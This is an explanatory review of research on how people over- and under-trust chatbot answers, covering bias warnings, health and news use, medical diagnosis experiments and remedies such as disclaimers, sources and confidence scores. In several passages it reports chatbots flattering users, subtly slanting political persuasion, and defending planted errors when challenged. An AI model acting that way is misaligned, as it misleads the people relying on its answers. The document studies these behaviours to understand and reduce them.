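Some influences also become hard to separate from a person's own thinking. Williams-Ceci suggests three ways in which writing with slanted suggestions could change an opinion. People may adjust their views to match what they wrote, infer their views from what they wrote, or find that the slanted points come to mind more easily. In each case, the new opinion no longer depends on trusting the tool, so someone who later learns that the tool was biased can stop trusting it and still keep the opinion. This would explain why the debriefing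 failed, although the researchers did not design the experiments to test these explanations.

Flattery may work partly through feelings. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, warnings about sycophancy made people trust the chatbot less but did not make them feel less understood or cared for. The researchers also suggest that a warning could backfire by making people feel they understand the system, a feeling that other studies have linked to greater reliance.

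A selective answer is even harder to correct. Fisher and colleagues found that their liberal, conservative and neutral chatbots used similar persuasive techniques but stressed different considerations. The conservative chatbot, for example, talked more about security. To correct for this, a user would have to think of the considerations that the chatbot left out, and knowing that it leans conservative gives her only a rough idea of what those might be.

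Resisting persuasion was easier in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment because participants had already stated a belief, ChatGPT openly argued against it, and the warning gave them a reason to resist. They could keep their opinion without estimating the size of any bias. But this kind of resistance protects mistaken beliefs as well as correct ones.

### A warning that reduced errors

A user who can check an AI's answers doesn't need to know how large its bias is. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested warnings on a task where participants could check the AI's answers. Participants looked at pictures of dark and light cells and used the more common colour to decide whether a patient had an invented disease. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 pictures. Its recommendations were right for 50 pictures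 and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same 60:40 mix of colours.

In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest received no figure. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people, tested a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The average numbers of mistakes, calculated from the published error rates, were:

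| Experiment | What participants read | Mistakes on the 10 pictures the AI got wrong | Mistakes on the other 50 | Total mistakes out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 1 | No figure | 2.9 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 2 | General warning | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 2 | No warning | 3.0 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | General warning | 3.2 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
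| 3 | No warning | 3.5 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI help | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

In the first two experiments, the warnings made people more accurate overall. People made fewer mistakes when the AI was wrong and only slightly more when it was right. The warnings therefore helped them tell right recommendations from wrong ones, rather than just making them more suspicious of every recommendation.

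They could do this because the right answer was visible in the picture. People who worked without the AI made about two mistakes in 60, while the AI made ten, so almost anything that led people to look at the picture instead of the recommendation would have helped. Chatbot users often can't check an answer this way.

The third experiment used the same general warning as the second, but the warning barely reduced mistakes while people were working with the AI. Vicente and Matute did not find out why. They suggest that a simple message may be too weak and that people may need more extensive or more noticeable warnings.

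When the warnings worked, they did not do so by improving people's estimates of the AI's accuracy. In the first experiment, the AI was wrong 17% of the time. Students who were given no figure estimated its error rate at 22%, which was closer than the 27% estimated by students who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong. Yet the students with no figure, whose trust was better calibrated, made more than twice as many mistakes on the pictures that the AI got wrong.

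Afterwards, participants classified more pictures without the AI. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning misclassified 24% of the kind of picture it had always got wrong. The figure was 15% for those who had read the warning and 6% for those who had never used the AI. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning kept people from picking up the AI's bias. This is plausible, but the difference between 24% and 15% was not statistically significant.

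Some of these later pictures had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer. In the first two experiments, the warnings did not significantly change how often people classified these pictures in line with the AI's bias. Questions about the death penalty or a city's budget resemble these pictures more than the ones with a clear majority of one colour.

### When doubt spreads to true statements

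Warnings about misinformation can make people doubt true statements as well as false ones. The Bad News game had this effect in most of the data on it. If most of the headlines someone sees are false, doubting all of them makes her more accurate on average, even if she can't tell which are false, but the same doubt makes her less accurate if most are true.

A warning on a single headline gives information about that headline, whereas a banner saying that a chatbot may be biased applies equally to every answer. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises research showing that warnings on disputed content make it seem less accurate, though the effects are modest and depend on the wording and on whether people trust the source of the warning. Because those warnings are specific, these findings give little reason to expect a general banner to work.

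The same summary also describes an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items make people find unlabelled ones more credible. The effect persists even after researchers explain how the labelling works. If a chatbot showed a bias warning only on questions about immigration, users might trust its answers about taxes more than before. The added trust would help them if the chatbot were slanted only on immigration, but would mislead them if its developer had overlooked a slant on taxes.

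### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gave people the same warning about an accurate model and a slanted one, so they can't show whether a warning reduces a model's influence in general or mainly when the model is wrong.

The difference matters a great deal for accuracy. Suppose that on some questions a user starts 20 points from the truth, and an accurate answer moves her 10 points closer. On other questions she starts out right, and a slanted answer pulls her 10 points away. Without a warning, she ends up 10 points off either way. Now suppose that a warning can reduce the influence of an answer by 28%, as in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, and that nine answers in ten are accurate:

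| Which answers the warning weakens | Error after an accurate answer | Error after a slanted answer | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| All | 12.8 | 7.2 | 12.2 |
| Only accurate ones | 12.8 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| Only slanted ones | 10.0 | 7.2 | 9.7 |

With these numbers, a warning that lowers the user's trust in all answers equally makes her less accurate. It would help her only if more than half of the answers were slanted. A warning that lowers her trust in only the slanted answers always helps, but only slightly when few answers are slanted.

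DiGiuseppe and Robison's result fits the second or third row, because their partisan warnings weakened arguments for the expert view. The autocomplete experiment fits the first or third row. Only the third row fits both, but the two warnings differed so much that the match may not be informative. Vicente and Matute's first two experiments come closest to the fourth row, and they used a task where people could see the right answer.

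A better experiment would use politically charged questions with checkable answers, such as how much a government spends on foreign aid or how the murder rate has changed. Some of the true answers should please one party and some the other. Participants would give an estimate, discuss it with a chatbot and then revise it. The researchers would randomly choose whether the chatbot was accurate or slanted, and whether the participant first read nothing, a general notice, a warning that named the true direction of the slant, or one that named the wrong direction. They could then compare how far participants moved their estimates with how close the final estimates were to the truth.

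Such an experiment would have to be large, because it would measure how much a warning's effect differs between two kinds of model. DiGiuseppe and Robison estimated the effect of their stronger warning by comparing two groups totalling about 1,070 people. If people's answers varied as much as in that study, measuring the difference between models with the same precision would take about four times as many people, or roughly 4,300, to test one warning and one kind of slant.

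## What goes wrong in everyday use with too much or too little trust?

The harm from misjudging a chatbot's answer depends on what the user wanted to know. Someone who accepts a wrong opening time wastes a bus fare, while someone who dismisses correct advice to go to hospital could die. The harm also depends on what the user would have done without the chatbot. A user who rejects its answer may ask a doctor instead, or may just guess.

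### Health questions

In March 2026, the American health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 32% of adults had asked an AI tool about their physical or mental health in the past year. In a second poll, in May, KFF (2026) found that 29% did so at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. The biggest increases were among first-time users and people aged 45 and over, according to NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*. Among chatbot users surveyed by Pew Research Center (2026), half said they had used one to look for the cause of symptoms, 44% to ask about treatments, and 29% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

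How much people say they trust AI's health answers depends on how pollsters ask. KFF found that 69% of those who had used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information. In a Gallup poll reported by PBS, recent users split about evenly between trusting its accuracy, distrusting it, and doing neither. The neutral option probably explains much of the gap. Among people who had not used AI for physical health, KFF found that 18% trusted it. Some non-users may be missing useful information, but people who distrust a tool tend to avoid it, so the figure doesn't show that their distrust is mistaken.

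Confidence has grown along with use. In 2024, KFF found that 56% of adults were not confident they could tell whether information from chatbots was true or false. In the 2026 poll, which asked specifically about health information, 56% were confident, as were 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly. Neither poll tested whether people could tell the difference.

About four in ten of those who had asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a doctor. Among users under 30, more than half did not. For a mild cold, skipping the doctor saves everyone time. But if the symptom needs treatment, the user may have relied too much on a chatbot's false reassurance, or too little on its correct advice to see a doctor. The polls don't distinguish between these cases. Seeing a doctor is also not always an option. The cost of a visit was a major reason for asking AI for 19% of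 users, and 18% said they had no regular doctor or could not get an appointment. If these users reject a good answer from AI, they may have no better source of advice.

### Where the right diagnosis gets lost

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

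The models did very well at naming conditions when they received the full scenario directly. People who used them did not:

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point in a participant's conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

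The control group did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Much of the first drop came from what participants told the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited what the model might suggest. One deliberately withheld information to check the model's suggestions against it later, which is a reasonable test but makes the suggestions less accurate in the meantime.

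The second drop happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. At best, about half of those conversations ended with the participant naming one. Leaving out a relevant suggestion is under-reliance, whether the participant doubted it or forgot it. But under-reliance was not the only problem, because participants chose among the suggestions little better than at random. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were relevant, compared with 39% of the conditions participants listed. Someone who copied every suggestion would have named a relevant condition about two times in three, but would also have listed roughly two irrelevant conditions for each relevant one.

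The models were much less reliable at choosing what to do. Even with the full scenario, they chose the right course of action in only 56% of cases. Participants chose it in 43%, with no significant difference between those who used a model and those who didn't. A user could therefore reasonably trust one of these models to suggest what might be wrong with her but doubt its advice to stay at home.

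Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. In separate conversations, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got advice from the model to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. Someone with this condition could die from following the advice to lie down or from ignoring the advice to seek care.

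All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. The participants were also imagining an illness, and people with real symptoms may describe them more fully. The experiment still gives good reason not to judge a medical chatbot only by how it performs alone. When Bean and colleagues had other language models play the patients, these simulated patients did better than the human participants.

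### What a blanket discount can cost

A user who discounts all AI advice might greatly underestimate how accurate the best medical systems have become. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. Both asked questions and ordered tests in simulated cases, but the physicians worked without the colleagues and reference books they would normally consult.

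A patient may get one diagnosis from a conversational AI system and another from a physician, and be unable to tell which is right. If the system is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the physician in 50, always accepting the system's diagnosis would give her the right one in 80 cases. If a general suspicion of AI led her to accept it in only half of the cases where the two disagreed, chosen at random, she would get the right one in about 65, which is 15 fewer.

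Microsoft's result doesn't carry over directly to someone typing symptoms into a chatbot at home. In a simulated case, the system gets the result of any test it orders, but a person at home can't order a blood test and may not mention the symptom that matters. The comparison also leaves out specialists and everything a doctor does besides diagnosis. Still, the result suggests that the fact that a diagnosis comes from an AI is no longer a safe reason to prefer a human one.

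People seem to react to the AI label itself. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 2,280 people the same medical advice, labeled as coming from a physician, an AI, or a physician working with an AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought AI was involved, and they were less willing to follow it.

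The lower ratings could still be rational. A physician can lose her licence, and a reader who can't judge the advice herself may sensibly consider who gave it. How much less she should trust the AI depends on how accurate the two sources are, which the experiment did not examine. Ratings may also overstate the label's effect on behaviour. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on sycophancy, people trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

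### News and facts

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, a serious problem with sources in 31%, and a major problem with accuracy in 20%.

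The last figure matters most to a reader who only wants to know what happened, and the 45% is not the chance that an answer is false. News is a hard subject for language models because it concerns events after their training, and developers have since replaced the models in this audit. Broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, so there is reason to look closely at what they counted as a problem. Even so, a reader who accepted all of these answers would often have been misinformed.

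People can also trust AI-labelled news too little. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi had 4,976 people in the United States and Britain rate headlines. An "AI-generated" label made people think a headline was less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether an AI or a person had written it. Labelling a headline false had an effect about three times as large. In a second experiment, they traced the effect of the "AI-generated" label to people's assumption that an AI had written the headline entirely by itself.

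A label that lowers belief in true and false headlines alike can leave readers less well informed. For example, an editor may use AI to tighten the wording of accurate reports, which readers then believe less because of the label.

Only 20% of American adults say it is easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). Meanwhile, daily use of chatbots has risen from 6% in 2024 to 11%, and daily use of AI-powered search results from 7% to 15% (AP-NORC, 2026).

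Checking a chatbot's answer also requires another source that the reader trusts. For figures on inflation or crime, this source is often a government agency. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the share among Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. The agencies can't have become both more and less reliable, so at least one group's trust must have shifted for another reason, most likely the change of president. A reader who compares a chatbot's figure with an official one may reject a correct answer because she distrusts the agency that confirms it.

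### Writing and research

People who write with a chatbot often copy its words into documents for others to read, so a single error they accept can mislead many people. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu and colleagues planted errors in a model's answers and recorded how 77 people clicked, scrolled and typed while working with it.

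Participants had up to 15 minutes for each of three kinds of task. They ranked 15 objects by usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The model ranked the objects wrongly, put 11 errors into its summary, and gave 20 pieces of false travel information, such as wrong admission prices. If a participant objected, the model defended the error.

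The researchers then looked for behaviours that were more common among people whose final work contained more of the errors. When planning the trip, these people copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and rarely edited the result. People who kept fewer errors pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text afterwards. They were also more likely to read the trip or summary task carefully before turning to the model. In the ranking task, people who relied heavily on the model went back to it for each object, while others read its answer once and then ranked the objects themselves.

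Doubt did not always protect people. Nine participants paused for a long time over the ranking, then wrote and rewrote a follow-up question. In one question, a participant pointed out that there is no air on the moon. These participants still tended to accept the model's answer, and one said that it had convinced them. They had noticed a problem but asked the same model about it, and its replies supported a false answer, much like those of the advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

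The study links these habits to over-reliance but doesn't show that they caused it, since someone short of time might both skip the reading and miss the errors. Most of the patterns also appeared in only one of the three tasks. More fundamentally, the study scored reliance only where the model was wrong, so a participant who ignored it completely would have scored perfectly on avoiding over-reliance. Pasting a good summary without changes can be a sensible use of time, and the study couldn't measure the hours or quality that an overcautious writer loses by redoing sound work.

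Too little trust causes losses that nobody reports. A student who distrusts every summary must read every article in full, including the irrelevant ones. A researcher who deletes a correct but surprising reference may never find it again. How much checking is sensible usually depends on which sources the user has at hand. If the original article is open in another window, a user can check a claim about sneezing in seconds, but checking an admission price in Copenhagen requires a search.

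### Contested and personal matters

People also tend to let a wrong answer pass when it fits what they already believe. Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025), in *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, asked 114 people in India and Ireland to look up openly LGBTQIA+ elected politicians using either ChatGPT 3.5 or Google. In India, each person answered three questions. The 25 people using ChatGPT gave 15 correct answers out of a possible 75, while the 25 using Google gave 70. ChatGPT denied that such politicians existed, invented names, and described heterosexual politicians as gay.

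Jacob and colleagues then interviewed 23 of the participants. Several who had used ChatGPT found its wrong answers believable because they fit their image of a politician or their belief that society was becoming more tolerant. One took a politician's long hair and marital problems as confirmation that he was gay. Another, surprised by how many LGBTQIA+ people supposedly held office, told friends about it. Over-reliance also harmed the politicians, because false claims about them were now circulating. One participant caught an error because he looked up the politician, who came from his own state.

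The interviews also show the opposite error. People who had used Google expressed more uncertainty about their answers, although those answers were correct far more often. They had to choose among many sources, whereas ChatGPT gave a single clear reply. One Google user thought ChatGPT would have saved an hour and removed any worry about accuracy. If users take the effort of searching as a sign that an answer is doubtful, they will trust the better-supported answer less.

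Jacob and colleagues use the term "Chat-Chamber" effect for when people accept a chatbot's errors that fit their views, without checking them. Their evidence that agreement caused people to accept the errors is limited. They did not compare errors that fitted participants' views with errors that contradicted them, and most of the people they interviewed were young, educated and sympathetic to the politicians in question. The ChatGPT group also couldn't use other sources to check its answers until after the task. The model was an early one with training data ending in 2021, and current chatbots that search the web would probably do much better on these questions.

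Personal advice can be harder to check because there may be no record to compare it with. In KFF's March poll, 16% of adults had asked AI about their mental health in the past year, including 28% of those under 30 and 30% of people without health insurance. Of those who had asked, 62% trusted AI to provide reliable information on the subject, and 42% had later seen a mental health professional. Cheng and colleagues found that an agreeable chatbot can do harm by confirming a user's one-sided account of a quarrel. But a user who dismisses all such advice as flattery may ignore a sound suggestion to apologise or get help, and the people least able to afford a therapist have the most to lose from that.

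Distrust can also make the advice worse. KFF found that 77% of adults were worried about the privacy of medical information they might give AI tools. Someone who leaves out her medication or her drinking for this reason may be sensibly protecting her privacy, but the answer she gets will be less suited to her. If she judges the chatbot by that answer, she will underestimate how well it could have done with the full facts.

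### What people question in real conversations

Biswas and Lin studied records of real conversations rather than artificial experimental tasks, and found that users questioned or disputed answers far more often in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned at least seven in ten replies. These sceptical conversations made up 14% of those that began with a request for technical help and 12% of those that began with a search for information, but only 5% of those that began with a writing task.

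This might mean that people let more errors through when they write, which would fit the copying that Liu and colleagues observed. However, someone who asks a chatbot to polish a letter usually supplies the facts herself, so she has less to question. Users also tend to test technical advice by following it, and they come back and say so if a suggested command fails.

The wording of an answer only weakly predicts whether the user will question it. When an answer expressed uncertainty, users were slightly more likely to ask for support or confirmation, relative to just carrying on (a ratio of 1.10), and slightly more likely to dispute it (1.04). Refusals were more strongly associated with both. But even with all the features they recorded, Biswas and Lin could predict users' next step only a little better than chance. They did slightly better with the topic, the purpose of the conversation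 and how far along it was.

Users who had just disputed a reply disputed the next one 35% of the time, compared with 10% for users who had just accepted one. About three quarters of that difference arose because some conversations contained more disputes throughout, and about a quarter came from the order of the replies. Scrutiny therefore seems to depend more on the person or the task than on the individual answer. Similarly, Yazan and colleagues found that some participants checked every answer and others checked none.

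Chatbots often gave users little to check. A phrase such as "studies show" may reassure users without giving them a link to check. About 32% of the replies appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The 32% may be too high, since a human check suggested that about a third of the detected appeals were not genuine. Even after correcting for this, appeals to authority were about 16 times as common as web addresses. The saved records may also have lost some links that users saw on screen.

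These records don't show which answers were right or what users checked elsewhere. Biswas and Lin also counted a reply only if the user wrote something afterwards, so the last answer in every conversation is missing. A user who got what she needed and left looks the same as one who decided the chatbot was useless. The collection contains only conversations that people shared publicly or agreed to donate, and these may differ from their private ones.

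### Why too little trust is harder to see

When someone rejects a correct answer, there is usually no record of the mistake. If a patient ignores a chatbot's correct suggestion and her illness gets worse, her family will probably blame the illness or the doctor who missed it. To count the case as under-reliance, someone would have to know what the chatbot told her, that it was right, and what would have happened if she had followed the suggestion.

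The people who trust chatbots least are missing from most of the data because they don't use chatbots. Conversation records and surveys of users both leave them out. Polls of the whole population include them, but can't show what answers chatbots would have given them.

Researchers add to the imbalance when they plant errors, as Liu and colleagues did, or choose questions that a model gets wrong, as Jacob and colleagues in effect did. Such designs suit the study of over-reliance, but under-reliance cannot occur when there are no right answers to reject. Readers of this research therefore see many examples of people believing false answers and few of people rejecting true ones, whatever the real proportion is.

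Bean and colleagues' experiment is useful partly because it recorded both what the models suggested and what participants did with it, which revealed correct suggestions that participants didn't use. Distrust was not necessarily the reason. Some participants may have overlooked a relevant condition in a long reply, or not understood that it mattered.

### How the costs change as models improve

As models become more accurate, distrusting all their answers does more harm, because more of the rejected answers are right. Checking every answer also becomes less useful, because there are fewer errors to find. The remaining errors are probably harder to spot, since developers and users tend to notice the obvious ones first, though this is more a plausible guess than an established finding.

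The table compares two models on 100 questions, half of which a user would answer correctly on her own. The assumptions are that she spends two minutes on each check, and that her checks catch 80% of the weaker model's errors but only 50% of the stronger model's.

| | Model right on 80 of 100 | Model right on 98 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers lost by rejecting 40% of answers at random, compared with accepting all | 12 | 19 |
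| Errors caught by checking every answer | 16 | 1 |
| Errors that remain after checking | 4 | 1 |
| Minutes of checking for each error caught | 12.5 | 200 |
| How many times as common among wrong answers a warning sign must be to justify rejection | more than 4 | more than 49 |

The last row uses the formula from Peh and colleagues, with equal losses from both kinds of mistake. An odd phrase or a missing source might justify rejecting the weaker model's answer but not the stronger one's. It could still justify looking up the stronger model's answer, since checking a right answer is a much smaller loss than rejecting it.

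Better models can still do more harm in total. The user in this example ends up with one undetected error instead of four, but she may start asking about more serious things. If the remaining error does more than four times as much damage as each of the earlier ones, she is worse off. Vafa and colleagues found a similar risk with more capable models.

Being equally suspicious of every answer is therefore a poor use of a careful user's time. With the stronger model, 200 minutes of checking to find one error is far too much for dinner recipes. But it is worth spending two minutes checking the dose of a child's medicine against the leaflet, even if the chatbot is right 98 times in 100.

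## What helps people tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones?

Checking only the answers that matter most saves time. It would save more if users could also see which answers were likely to be wrong. Researchers have tried to help by adding something to each answer, such as a disclaimer, an expression of doubt, an explanation, a link or a confidence score.

A remedy should at least reduce over-reliance by more than it increases under-reliance. This test is lenient because most chatbots give far more right answers than wrong ones, so a small rise in the share of right answers people reject can outweigh a larger fall in the share of wrong answers they accept.

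### Disclaimers, highlighted words and partial answers

In an experiment with 400 people, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways to help people judge a chatbot's advice. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test, read advice written by GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice was wrong about half the time. One group read the advice with nothing added, and a second also saw a reminder to verify it. A third saw highlights on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. The fourth read an argument that supported an answer without stating it.

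The table covers cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice:

| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Ratio of the two | d′ (calculated from the shares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 0.70 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Partial answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 0.53 |

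Bo and colleagues judged the remedies by the ratio, and only the disclaimer significantly improved it. Highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 18 percentage points and of right advice by 14, so it seems mostly to have made people more cautious.

The disclaimer's success is surprising, since most of the general warnings described earlier did little. It may have worked because it came with every piece of advice and asked people to do something specific, and because they could work out the answer from the text in front of them. But the result may also have been due to chance. The researchers made a dozen comparisons of this kind without correcting for their number, and the groups' final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly. They also point out that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that never changes.

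The disclaimer had no clear benefit in a second task, in which the same people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar and the partial answers left out the last step of the calculation. The share of people who moved at all towards harmful advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards helpful advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. People's ability to tell helpful advice from harmful advice stayed about the same, with a d′ of roughly 0.3 in both groups. Yet the ratio of the helpful share to the harmful share rose from 1.07 to 1.18, which shows that this ratio can improve when people merely become more cautious.

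Another problem with highlighting is that it marked words to which the model had given a low probability, which doesn't always indicate uncertainty about the facts. The model may only be choosing between synonyms, such as "big" and "large". People who saw the highlights rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw plain advice did.

Users could not rely on their own certainty in place of these signals. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they decided correctly.

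### Expressions of doubt

In 2024, Kim, Liao and colleagues tested the effect of an AI expressing doubt in ordinary words (*I'm Not Sure, But*). They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. Half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" for one group, and with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" for another. Everyone could search the web.

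People who saw the AI's answers without any expressions of doubt got 64% of the questions right. Those who saw first-person doubt got 73% right. Those who saw impersonal doubt got 68% right, but that improvement was not significant. People without the AI did best, at 74%, partly because the AI was so unreliable and partly because they used a web search for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% among people who saw the AI's answers without any doubt.

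Within the two groups that saw expressions of doubt, the researchers compared doubtful answers with the rest:

| | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First person, no doubt in this answer | 92% | 44% |
| First person, doubt in this answer | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal, no doubt in this answer | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal, doubt in this answer | 83% | 48% |

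Both kinds of doubt pass the basic test, though the impersonal phrases barely do. The analysis was exploratory, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The researchers had chosen at random which answers expressed doubt, so the doubt gave no information about which answers were wrong. It seems to have helped by making people look elsewhere. In the first-person group, people used their own web searches for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. The same phrases would be less useful to someone who had no other source to check.

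Random expressions of doubt would also be less useful with a better chatbot. If these estimates hold, random first-person doubt lowers people's accuracy once the AI is right more than about 74% of the time, because it then leads them to lose more right answers than they gain. For impersonal doubt, the threshold is about 57%. To be useful, a more accurate chatbot's doubt would have to appear mainly when the chatbot was wrong. This is possible to some extent because Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers could.

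### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Three of the same researchers later worked with others to study a larger set of signals in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). They had 308 people each answer eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Theta's answers, half of which were wrong, came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

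| What came with the answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which is why a wrong answer without an explanation or sources was more convincing than a right one. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, so they could help someone who trusts an accurate chatbot too little, but they are a poor way to expose mistakes. Sources clearly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, reducing agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raising agreement with right answers by 6.

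Many people benefited little from the links because they never clicked on one (189 of 308). When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were usually wrong too, but they gave the right answer more often than people who had sources and didn't open them (37% of the time compared with 24%). Clicking may not have caused the difference, since more careful people may click more. Most links in this experiment led to accurate and relevant pages, which users can't take for granted elsewhere.

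Some participants treated the mere presence of links as a sign of credibility, and links also made people less inclined to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was right, 71% wanted to ask one after a bare answer, compared with 34% after an answer with sources and 13% after an answer with sources and an explanation. The drops were smaller when Theta was wrong.

An explanation can help people spot a wrong answer if it contains a visible mistake. One wrong answer from Theta was that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People agreed with those answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent.

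This evidence is weaker than the result for sources. The contradictions arose by accident in three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how often people would reject a right answer because of a careless detail in its explanation.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that earlier research on other AI systems also found that explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance. But *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes work in which easy-to-digest explanations did reduce it. A likely reason is that some explanations are easier to check than others. Given two population figures, a reader can test a claim with one division, but checking a long argument about tax law may take more work than answering the original question.

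### Confidence scores

A chatbot's confidence scores are well calibrated if they match how often it is right. About 80% of the answers it scores at 80%, for example, should be correct. As with trust, calibration does not guarantee discrimination, so to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, the scores must also be higher for the right ones. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which answers are wrong.

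Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how much it matters whether an AI's confidence labels match its accuracy. They had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on ten of them. Each piece of advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles the label matched the advice, with high for right advice or low for wrong advice. On seven it was the reverse, and on the other five it was medium.

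Good labels raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points over their first answers, while bad labels raised it by only 2. Bad labels led people to accept more wrong advice when its label was high and reject more right advice when its label was low. The researchers also used an index of how often people who had started out wrong rejected right advice. A score of 1 means that they rejected it as often as they accepted it. The score was 0.54 with good labels and 6.29 with bad ones.

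Fregosi and colleagues call the good labels "calibrated", but these labels were much more accurate than calibration requires. On those eight puzzles, all advice labelled high was right and all advice labelled low was wrong. The 20-point gain is therefore an optimistic estimate of what a real model's scores could achieve. Some of the difference may also have come from the puzzles, because good and bad labels appeared on different ones, in the same order for everyone.

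People barely noticed whether the labels were good or bad. They rated the advice's usefulness at 2.21 out of 4 with good labels and 2.09 with bad ones. Their ratings depended more on the confidence level the label showed, at 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people whether an AI's confidence scores matched its accuracy. In their first experiment, 126 people identified American cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its confidence scores averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photographs, people said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one chose correctly, no better than guessing. Most thought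 the scores were accurate.

Over the next 30 photographs, the AI improved people's accuracy by 12 percentage points when its scores were well calibrated, but by only 7 when they were too high or too low.

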